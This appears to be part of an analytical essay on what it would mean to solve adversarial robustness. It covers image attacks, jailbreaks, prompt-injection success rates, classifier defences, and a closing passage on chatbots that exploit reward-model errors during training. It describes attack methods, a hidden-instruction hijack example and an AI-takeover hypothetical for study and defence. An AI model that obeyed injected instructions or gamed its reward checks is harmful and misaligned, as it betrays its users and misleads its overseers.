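With *A* = 95%, *q* = 1% and equal costs, the robust model needs at least 94.05% accuracy to be worth having. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need one, but they allow for exceptions such as lending, where a fraudster can move the money out of reach and an attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. If an attack costs 100 times as much (*k* = 100), the same formula gives a minimum accuracy of only 47.3%.

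No real model is as robust as they assume. At the 2024 record network's measured accuracy under attack, the break-even share of attacks was 7.3% if an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and about 0.08% if it costs 100 times as much. All these figures treat the share of attacks, *q*, as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. A company that leaves its model undefended because attacks are rare may attract more of them once attackers find out.

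The other defence of small-change research is that it was a test problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors chose it because it was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. So far, solutions have mostly not carried over. The best methods train directly against the changes used in the test, and their robustness does not seem to extend to other kinds of change. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier benchmark with a wide range of attacks, on which the best method kept only 3.3% accuracy under the worst attack.

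Goodfellow still considers the research useful as basic science, and he may be right even if it secures nothing today. For security, the test problem is useful only when a method also helps against changes it wasn't trained on. Researchers can check this by testing on kinds of change that were left out of training, as Gilmer and colleagues recommend.

### What happens when attackers try again

A low success rate per attempt protects a system only if attackers can't make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

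$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini explains what 70% robust accuracy means to an attacker: "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". The formula gives a 76% chance that at least one of the four attempts works. The table shows how quickly the risk grows for smaller values of *p*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
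|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A developer who wants the total risk to stay below 1% over 10,000 attempts needs each attempt to have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million independent test attempts, even if all of them fail, and the result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

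Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of working on any target, or that attacks always work on one target in a hundred and never on the rest. In the second case, someone who attacks one particular target 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. But someone who will accept any target can try 100 different ones and has a 63% chance of at least one success, as in the first case. Weaknesses confined to a few targets therefore leave most individual users safe but not the system as a whole.

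Some images take far more queries to attack than others. Evans's 2018 talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* showed results for an attack that could only send images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and observe the output. The attack succeeded on the five easiest images after roughly 10,000 to 14,000 queries each, while the hardest withstood 256,000. An attacker who needed 20 successes and picked images at random used 3.86 times as many queries as the best possible choice of images would have required. A simple rule for picking promising images reduced this to 1.30 times. The average number of queries over random images therefore overstates how many a selective attacker needs.

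One success can also make later ones easier. Evans described a program that disguises malicious PDF files by inserting, deleting and replacing parts at random. It runs each version in a simulated computer to check that the file still does its damage, and keeps the versions that the detector rates most harmless. One insertion was enough to disguise 162 of 500 files. Once an attacker knows such a trick, *p* for the next file is much higher than for the first. Hiding the detector's score didn't prevent this kind of search, because the program could work from a yes-or-no answer alone.

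Limits on the number of attempts help more. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every part of the software and the model. They recommend that a system stop accepting inputs and stop revealing its answers after it receives several suspicious inputs. With *p* = 1% and five attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 4.9%. However, this assumes that the attacker can't open another account. If he can, the limit only adds the price of an account to every five attempts, which may or may not be enough to make the attack unprofitable.

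Detection limits an attacker even when the number of attempts isn't capped. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, and the defender detects a fraction *d* = 10% of failures and permanently bans the attacker at the first detection. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), or about 9%. Without detection, the attacker would eventually succeed. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban users the first time they upload a forbidden picture, which would make attacks that need many tries impractical. The defender also has to account for the harm done by mistaken bans.

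### How cryptographers measure security

Cryptography deals with repeated attempts by making the chance of success extremely small. The widely used cipher AES scrambles messages with a secret key at least 128 bits long. A random guess at a 128-bit key has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. In the interview, Carlini estimates that one determined person could perhaps run 2⁶⁰ steps of computation on his own machine, and that a nation could probably manage 2⁸⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ guesses would have only about a one in 280 trillion chance of finding the key.

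Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the work needed to break it, and compare every new attack with trying all the keys. They would call a 2¹²⁷-step attack on AES a break, even though nobody could ever carry it out, because attacks only get better. They therefore learn of a weakness long before it puts anyone in danger.

Nobody has proved that the AES cipher resists every attack. Researchers proposed ciphers, attacked one another's designs and changed whatever failed, and the result has withstood decades of attempts by leading cryptographers. Researchers can prove that several known types of attack do no better than trying every key, but a new type might. Other ciphers have a firmer foundation because breaking them would mean solving a mathematical problem believed to be hard, such as finding the factors of very large numbers.

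Carlini thinks a defence for neural networks might earn trust the way the AES cipher did, though he would prefer one with a known reason for working. He adds that this may be harder for a model because it has to be useful first, while a cipher only has to resist attack.

Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, compares the attack success rates that three fields accept, with credit to Evans:

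| Field | Accepted success rate | Rate that counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Security of computer systems | 2⁻³² (one in 4.3 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (one in two) | 2⁰ (every time) |

If one attack in a million succeeded, the risk over 10,000 attempts would stay below 1%, but conventional systems count as broken at roughly that rate. Carlini concludes that adversarial machine learning resembles cryptography before the 1940s, when Claude Shannon gave the field its mathematical theory.

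The comparison is striking but rough. The cryptography figure is the chance that one blind guess is right, while the machine learning figure is presumably the share of test images for which a long, well-informed search succeeds. A blind guess would succeed much less often than such a search. A fairer comparison would measure how much work each success takes.

Researchers can measure how much work a known attack on a model takes, but they have no benchmark like cryptography's search of all possible keys. A defence may seem to take years of computation to break until somebody finds a search method that takes minutes. Carlini recalls breaking one defence, published at a leading security conference, in an hour or two. The work needed to break a model therefore depends on what attackers have thought of so far.

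A successful attack is also harder to define than in cryptography. A key is either right or wrong, but people may disagree about whether an altered picture still shows a cat. Evans notes that cryptographers specify the attacker's computing resources, while adversarial examples researchers mostly specify only whether the attacker can see inside the model. Certificates come closest to a cryptographic guarantee, but they cover changes up to a certain size rather than setting a minimum amount of work for the attacker.

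### Why flawed software is often secure enough

Ordinary software always has flaws too, and banks and hospitals still rely on it. It may be unreasonable to hold a model to a higher standard than the software around it.

This reply is sound and is the main argument for the security standard. Evtimov and colleagues trace the idea to the "work factor" principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. A designer following it compares the cost of breaking a system with the attacker's resources. Perfect security is usually impossible, so the designer adds barriers until an attack isn't worth the effort. Ideally, a small effort by the defender forces the attacker to make a much larger one.

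Some of these barriers control how inputs reach the model. An attacker who has to fool a camera needs a printed object or a projector, and the attack has to work from the camera's position. Evtimov and colleagues found that such objects fool a model in some frames of a video but not in others, so rapidly changing answers can be a warning sign. Using several kinds of sensor should make the attack even more expensive.

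Other barriers limit what a fooled model can do. Carlini gives the example of an AI agent that fills in web pages. Ordinary code can stop the agent from typing into a password box, even if an attacker persuades the model to try. This block can fail if a website builds its password box in a way the code doesn't recognise. Carlini's best guess is that models will stay about as vulnerable as they are now and that developers will have to build systems that tolerate the models' mistakes, much as companies require a colleague to approve changes to important code.

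Malware detection already works like this. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy statistical detectors even though they assume a motivated attacker could fool them. The detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, or when they rely on features of a program that are hard to change.

The analogy with software doesn't excuse every weak model. A conventional system that an attacker could enter on every second try would not count as secure, even though all software has bugs. The analogy also assumes that someone has estimated the costs and gains, but some harms are too large to price, and the costs and gains can change while the system stays the same. For example, the cost *c* falls for everybody if someone publishes a program that automates an attack, and the gain *G* rises if a company lets its chatbot issue refunds.

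### Fast repair as an alternative aim

Software companies also rely on repairing flaws quickly after someone finds them. Dai and colleagues argue that researchers who study adversarial examples should adopt this aim, which they call resilience. Under the usual definition of robustness, the defender releases one model and loses if any attack succeeds too often, however quickly the defender recovers.

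Their definition adds time. Let *M_t* be the model in use at time *t*, *K(t)* the set of attack types known to attackers by then, and *L* the model's error rate under a set of attacks. Suppose that a new type of attack appears at time *t′*. A resilient defence has to meet four conditions:

- **Old attacks.** The error under attacks known before *t′* is at most *δ_k*.
- **The new attack on arrival.** The error once the new attack is included is at most *δ_u*, which may be larger than *δ_k*.
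- **Recovery.** Within a short time Δ*t*, the defender has an updated model whose error under all of these attacks, including the new one, is at most *δ_k*:

$$L\left(M_{t'+\Delta t},\,K(t')\right)\le\delta_k$$

- **Clean inputs.** The error on unaltered inputs never exceeds *δ_c*.

The condition on arrival means that resilience can't fully replace robustness, because the model needs some resistance to attacks nobody has seen. The 3.3% accuracy on the broad benchmark suggests current methods would fail this condition for any useful *δ_u*.

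Fast repair can make attacks unprofitable even when the model isn't robust to them, because it limits how long an attacker can reuse one that works. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and earns $500 a day, so it breaks even after 20 days. If the defender repairs the model within ten days, the attacker loses at least $5,000. Fast repair doesn't help when the first success does all the damage. The attacker also earns money before the defender notices the attack, so one that stays hidden long enough can still be profitable.

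Repairing a model is harder than correcting a line of code. Dai and colleagues list several obstacles:

- The defender sees only the altered inputs, without their correct labels or the originals.
- An attacker who knows that the model learns from its inputs can feed it bad examples to damage it, which is called poisoning.
- Training on a new attack can make the model forget how to resist old ones.
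- Adversarial training usually needs many examples, while a fast repair has to work with a few.

They therefore also propose an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns exactly how each new attack works, for instance because researchers publish it. The defender can then generate as many examples as needed from his own labelled data, so missing labels and poisoning are no longer problems. In 2024, Dai and colleagues knew of no work that directly addressed even this version. They wanted a standard test for it that would also measure how long each update takes.

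A repair also has to stop more than the exact attack that prompted it. Evtimov and colleagues warn that retraining on each new attack can become an endless cycle, because attackers adapt. In 2026, He and colleagues retrained language-model agents on thousands of known prompt injections, but unfamiliar attacks still hijacked some of the agents in more than a quarter of the test tasks. If a new variant costs the attacker $100 and each repair takes the defender a week of work, the attacker will still profit even if repairs are very fast.

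## Solved for language models: jailbreaks and prompt injection

Companies that sell chatbots and AI agents publish success rates for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and for prompt injections, where someone else hides instructions in what the model reads. Some of these rates are close to zero. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests that a 2026 Anthropic model may have dealt with one form of the problem. Such claims are hard to judge by the standards used for image classifiers, because most of those standards rely on things that language models lack.

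### Why the image definitions don't carry over

The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) explains the difficulty. A perturbation budget ε makes sense for images because the attack starts from a photograph whose label should stay the same. A jailbreak has no such starting point, and a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb no matter what the user types, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write.

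In the style of the earlier definitions, a model *M* would be perfectly resistant to jailbreaks if

$$H(M(x))=0\quad\text{for every text }x.$$

Here *M(x)* is the model's answer, and *H* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The formula contains no ε. It also contains no correct label *y*, so *H* alone determines whether an answer counts as a failure, and there is no agreed definition of harm.

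To decide whether an attack had succeeded, early researchers searched the answers for certain phrases. Most now use another language model as a judge. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can also fool judges. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses. Human judges don't fully solve these problems, because non-experts can't easily tell whether bomb instructions would work.

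Some inputs meet the formula's definition of a failure without revealing any weakness. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user already had the text.

The formula is also easy to satisfy, since a program that answers "I can't help with that" to every request never produces anything harmful. For images, requiring a minimum clean accuracy rules out such useless models, but a chatbot has no single task on which to measure accuracy. The developer therefore has to decide which harmless requests matter and how many refusals users will accept.

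An attacker who wants forbidden information from a language model may also be able to retrain it to comply, and won't mind if this damages its other abilities. Allowing retraining would make no sense for image classifiers, because the attacker could simply make the classifier inaccurate, and nobody would learn anything from his success. Publishing a language model's parameters lets attackers retrain it, so a developer who does this needs a much stronger kind of robustness than one who keeps the model on his own servers.

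### Whether research is making progress

Rando and colleagues conclude that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They also answer four objections.

One view is that the field is finally working on the right problem. Small pixel changes were always a stand-in for real attacks. Researchers could have invented a similar stand-in for language models, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but they chose to study real attackers, which makes the problem look harder. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They think research on vague problems is worthwhile when it exposes a clear and immediate danger, but that researchers who want scientific understanding should pick narrow problems they can define exactly. This is reasonable advice for science but less convincing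 for security, since robustness to small pixel changes has mostly failed to carry over to other attacks.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. They add that detecting trouble from a model's internal signals, one of the methods people hope will work, failed for images once attackers adapted. The objection is still partly right, because a developer can choose to refuse doubtful requests, whereas a classifier that answers "I don't know" to every doubtful picture would be much less useful.

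Some people argue that models don't need to be robust, because filters and other safeguards around them can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these safeguards have protected users. But they worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated system whose parts are secret, and that a result may no longer apply a month later because companies change their systems without announcing it.

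The last objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful answers under a good enough attack.

The title of their paper is stronger than their argument supports. They show that progress is hard to measure and that nobody has a guarantee of robustness. The companies could still have made attacks rarer or harder to carry out, as they claim.

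### Three pass marks for jailbreaks

Whether a jailbreak defence has succeeded depends on what its developer wanted to prevent.

The strictest aim is that the model never produces a harmful output, as in the formula above. This suits content that does damage by existing, such as sexual images of children. For dangerous knowledge it is too strict, because it rules out answers that anyone could find in a library. It is also too lax, because a model can meet it while answering a series of innocent questions whose answers are dangerous when combined.

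A developer can aim instead to rule out universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most or all forbidden questions in some area. Ruling these out helps because a complicated project, such as making a weapon, requires answers to many questions. An attacker who has to invent a new trick for each one may give up or make a mistake.

The aim closest to the actual danger is that the model gives no real help to someone who would use it to do harm. What matters is then the difference that the model makes:

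$$\text{uplift}=P(\text{success with the model})-P(\text{success without it})$$

The person without the model still has books, search engines and friends. This is the hardest standard to test, because nobody can run the experiment with real terrorists.

Suppose that testers ask a model 1,000 forbidden questions and get 30 harmful answers, each with a different trick, and that all 30 answers are in textbooks. The model has failed to avoid harmful outputs, but the testers haven't found a universal jailbreak, and the answers provide little or no uplift. Now suppose that the testers get only one harmful answer, but it solves the step at which every previous attempt to make a weapon had failed. The testers still haven't found a universal jailbreak, and there are far fewer harmful outputs, but this result is more dangerous.

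### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its best-known jailbreak defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), to stop universal jailbreaks. Separate models, called classifiers, monitor a chatbot's conversations and block forbidden ones. Anthropic writes rules for what is and isn't allowed (the "constitution"), uses language models to generate many examples of both, and trains the classifiers on these. An attacker has to get a useful answer without triggering the classifiers.

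The test relied on thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. A language model grades whether an answer gives real help by comparing it with a list of topics that a full answer should cover, and the answer has to cover a minimum number of them. The grade also depends on technical depth, whether the answer offers concrete steps, and whether an incomplete answer still makes significant progress.

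This avoids mistaking every answer that isn't a refusal for a successful attack. But the criteria mostly measure coverage and detail, so an answer could score well even if its instructions wouldn't work. The test may therefore overstate how much help an attacker got, which is safer than understating it.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of the system, and at least one participant found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had made universal jailbreaks rare but had not eliminated them.

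Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present a successor that changes the design in three ways:

- An "exchange classifier" reads the question and the answer together. An answer that looks harmless by itself may be recognisable as dangerous next to the question.
- A cheap classifier checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive one.
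- Small programs called probes look for signs of forbidden content in the chatbot's own internal signals. They cost little because the chatbot computes those signals anyway.

The system refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests. It needs 40 times less computation than another Anthropic design, an exchange classifier that checks everything. That comparison doesn't show how much computation the defence adds to an undefended chatbot.

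Even with a refusal rate this low, most of the requests refused are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a system that catches every dangerous request still refuses about 50 harmless ones for each dangerous one.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system, about a year of full-time work for one person. No attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as a model without the defence would. This is a good result for a precisely stated goal, but an attack that got full answers to seven of the questions would not have counted against the system, and seven answers might be enough for an attacker.

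We can use the number of hours to estimate what an attack would cost. The UK's AI Security Institute, which red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system, also measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. If successes came at a constant average rate, 1,700 hours without one would give 95% confidence that a success takes more than about 570 hours on average. At $100 an hour, 570 hours would cost $57,000. A lone attacker might not be able to pay this, but a government or a rich criminal group easily could.

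The estimate weights every hour of red-teaming equally, although one very skilled attacker may achieve more than a hundred beginners. It also counts only the effort needed to discover the attack, not the effort others need to reuse it.

### Jailbreak tests in September 2026

More recent reports use several standards for passing at once. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a report on the model it released on 22 September, says testers found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in its safeguards against cyberattacks. This standard allows some jailbreaks, depending on how much damage they could do, so it is closer to the aim of giving no real help than to avoiding every harmful output.

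Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for these classifiers until it can reduce their false alarms. A classifier scores each conversation, and its developer sets the threshold at which the system intervenes. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work, so a developer can always lower the jailbreak rate by refusing more requests. Anyone comparing two jailbreak rates needs to know the refusal rate for each system.

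OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes tests of the model without the classifiers that protect it in use. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that other AI models generated about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Half the prompts come from an attacker that played no part in training Astra, to check whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower ones for its earlier models, but acknowledges that part of the difference arises because the prompts were designed to beat the earlier models.

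The other test is more demanding. The attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of their *n* attempts. Here, too, the attackers differed from those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models. This is decent evidence of progress against attackers who work by trial and error, but it doesn't cover human experts who know how the defence works and have months to attack it.

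### Low success rates and limits on damage

Success is easier to define for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. If hidden text tells an agent to email the attacker, a tester can check whether the agent sent the email. Rando and colleagues agree, but point out that realistic tests take a lot of work to build, because the agent needs working tools and a believable set of files and messages. As with jailbreaks, the possible attacks also have no natural limit.

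A developer can aim for a low attack success rate, so that the model rarely follows a hidden instruction, or limit what a hijacked agent can do, so that little happens when the model does follow one. If attackers hijack an agent that can make bank transfers in 0.1% of attempts, and an agent that can only show its user a summary in 20%, the first has a much lower attack success rate but could easily be more dangerous.

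The case for limiting damage comes mainly from conventional security. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to assume that a hijacked agent can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, therefore wants ordinary software to restrict the agent's actions. He likes a simple rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that reads e-mails from strangers would lose access to any tool its owner wouldn't give to a stranger.

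The software developer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" when one agent can see private data, reads material that outsiders may have written, and can send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data in the obvious way. Meta's "rule of two" therefore allows an agent at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions.

Such rules reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. In a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Pillar Security researcher Ariel Fogel said that some attacks work with only two of the properties. He also described cases where a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it included the commands the attacker needed. CaMeL, which uses ordinary software to check where each piece of data came from, gives a firmer guarantee but can't do every task.

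Limits on damage also make an agent less useful. People want agents that can read their mail and act on it, which requires all three properties in the trifecta. A company that sells such an agent needs attacks to succeed rarely, in addition to limiting the damage they can do.

### The newest prompt injection rates

Several of the latest figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs contests in which people attack AI agents. Model developers then test their models on attacks from these contests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Attackers succeeded against it in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, they succeeded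 in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on against 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

Other figures come from the companies' own attackers. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, an adaptive automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on two kinds of task with up to 200 attempts.

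| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan attacks, published by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% with 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan attacks, published by Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan attacks, published by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan attacks, published by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
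| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% of individual queries |
| Anthropic's adaptive attacker, web browsing | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% of individual attacks; 1.4% with the newest safeguards |
| 129 web-browsing scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7%; 0% with added safeguards |
| Coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Tasks in a graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% with 1 attempt, 78.6% within 200; 57.1% within 200 with safeguards |

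### Why the rates can't be compared

Claude Opus 5 may well be harder to hijack than GPT-6 Astra, but we can't tell by how much from the table because their rates come from different Gray Swan tests. Astra's rate is about four times as high as Opus 5's. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was in both tests, and its rate was 27.0% in Astra's test and 20.0% in the other. Something besides the model must have differed, perhaps the choice of attacks, the safeguards or the settings. Scaling Astra's 8.5% down in the same proportion gives about 6.3%, but there is no reason to think that every model's rate would change by the same factor.

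Comparing models within one test is safer. Astra's rate is less than a third of Sol's, and Opus 5's is well under half of Opus 4.8's, with both models in each pair facing the same attacks. The lower rates show real progress against those attacks, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt, since most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked excellent against fixed attacks.

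The rates also measure different things. A rate "within 15 attempts" is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Anthropic's browser test and OpenAI's internal test report the share of single attacks that work, which is much lower. With the newest safeguards, 1.4% of roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, which is between 31 and 45 successes. At 100 attempts per environment, those attacks would cover only 22 to 32 environments. The successes could all have come from one environment, which would mean the agent is safe almost everywhere, or every environment could have failed at least once, which would mean a patient attacker always gets in.

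The formula for repeated attempts converts between per-attempt success rates and success rates over many attempts only if the attempts are independent, and they clearly aren't. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but all 200 failed on more than a fifth of the tasks. For Opus 5, independent attempts at 0.2% each would give a success rate of about 3% within 15 attempts. The measured rate is 2.0%, so some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others.

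Robustness may depend more on the task than on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack on the coding tasks, but attacks succeeded on more than three quarters of the tasks in a graphical interface. A company that uses the model to operate office software could not judge its risk from the coding result.

Resistance to prompt injection also doesn't imply resistance to misuse. Opus 5.5 is at least about as good as Opus 5 at ignoring hidden instructions, but in Anthropic's tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. A model that recognises whose instructions to follow may still fail to refuse a malicious request from that person.

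### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Organisations that have taken a position on this are mostly pessimistic. OpenAI's post about its web-browsing agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. The company aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

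OpenAI trained a language model to search for attacks on its agent. The model can test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and improve the attack before settling on it. OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that worked. In one of them, a hidden message made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. Outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check any action it asks them to confirm.

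David C supports this pessimism by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers eventually solved this completely by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that data is never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives all its text in one sequence and predicts what comes next. Training it to prefer its user's instructions, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't enforce.

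He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that others can trick into misusing its powers. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He writes that a language model may be a bad fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk, and he tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" the attacks.

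The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a report on the security of AI agents in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while this one lists documented vulnerabilities and breaches. The AppSec Adventures blog post *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026) cites the report for the same argument about a single stream of text and concludes that the flaw is permanent.

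Fogel, an OWASP contributor, made a slightly weaker claim in his talk. He called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem and said developers have to contain attacks until models and the software running them can enforce a firm separation of privileges. His claim allows that someone may build such a model. OWASP's top ten risks, updated in August 2026, still put prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that organisations have recorded relatively few incidents.

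### The case for optimism

A language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will keep them apart. It could still, in principle, learn to distinguish them almost every time. People also take in instructions and data through the same eyes. A secretary who opens a letter saying "send all passwords to this address" understands that it isn't an order from her employer, although nothing in her brain marks the letter as data.

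The recent figures fit this view. The Decoder's headline is based on tests in which no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's added safeguards on. An optimist can also say that "fully solved" is an unreasonable demand. Nobody has eliminated phishing, but companies still let their staff use e-mail. OpenAI says it wants users to trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. An agent could meet that goal and still fail sometimes, as long as it was no easier to trick than the colleague.

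The argument about people is sound, and it makes "impossible" too strong a word for anything except a guarantee about the model alone. But there is much weaker evidence that any model has become as reliable as a person. Zero failures in 129 scenarios gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate on similar scenarios is below about 2.3%, and a real attacker wouldn't keep to similar scenarios. Without the added safeguards, the failure rate was 3.7%. When Anthropic announced its best results up to then, in its earlier post about browsers, it still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

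The comparison with a colleague also leaves out scale. A criminal who tricks one employee has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. If a million copies of an agent read the same poisoned web page, and the attack has a 0.2% chance of working on each, the attacker hijacks about 2,000 of them with one piece of text. An agent that is as hard to trick as a careful person may therefore still be worth attacking. The damage depends on what its developer allowed it to do.

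## Solved as the absence of catastrophic failure

In 2023, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed calling adversarial robustness solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Most errors would not violate this standard.

This standard tolerates any loss that stays limited. An AI system that trades for its owner would meet it even if cheaters could always get 10% more out of the system than they should. Attackers could even divert most of a system's resources for a while, as long as they did no permanent harm and eventually ran out of ways to exploit it. Or suppose a flaw in a self-driving car's training rewards it for circling the block whenever it passes certain stickers. Someone with the stickers could make the passengers very late but couldn't make the car crash.

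The FAR.AI researchers mean this to be a low standard. A system can meet it while making mistakes that would ruin its leaderboard score, or that a company losing money to fraud would find unacceptable.

### Rare errors that nobody can undo

This standard allows many ordinary mistakes but almost no irreversible ones. Suppose one system makes a harmless mistake in 30% of attacks, while another errs only once in ten million uses, but each error kills thousands of people. The second system has a much lower error rate, but over 100 million uses it would fail about ten times on average and have about a 0.005% chance of never failing, so only the first meets the standard. For the second to have less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe over those uses, its failure rate would have to fall to about one in ten billion, which is far too low to confirm by random testing.

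### "Cannot be exploited" and "will not be exploited"

A critic of the proposal objected that a system would also meet the standard if nobody tried to exploit it. If a carefully worded message could make the software in a chemical plant release poison, but everyone able to write it was afraid of prison, the plant would be safe only as long as that fear deterred them.

This distinction hardly matters for fraud, where the security standard is only that a plausible attacker wouldn't profit, but it matters a lot for catastrophes, where deterrence has to work on everybody, every time. FAR.AI researchers describe a future in which the threat of retaliation is the main protection for vulnerable AI systems, as it is for countries with nuclear weapons. They consider this unstable, partly because it is often hard to find out who carried out a cyberattack.

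It therefore seems best to read "cannot practically be exploited" as meaning that an attack would take more skill or computing power than any attacker has. This again requires a threat model, because someone has to estimate attackers' skill and computing power, and that estimate can go out of date.

The critic also pointed out that an AI system that had taken over the world would meet the standard, because nobody would be left who could exploit it, even though the takeover was itself a catastrophe. The standard therefore can't define safe AI. It covers only harm that comes from exploiting a system, not harm that a system does without anyone tricking it.

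### When training finds the checker's errors

The FAR.AI researchers were mainly worried about attacks without a human attacker. Developers increasingly use one AI system to train or check another. In a common method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For an answer *y*, the reward model's score can be written as

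$$\hat R(y)=R(y)+e(y)$$

Here *R(y)* is the score that careful people would give, and *e(y)* is the reward model's error. Training searches for answers with a high total, which can come from a better answer or from one that the reward model overrates, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes the two.

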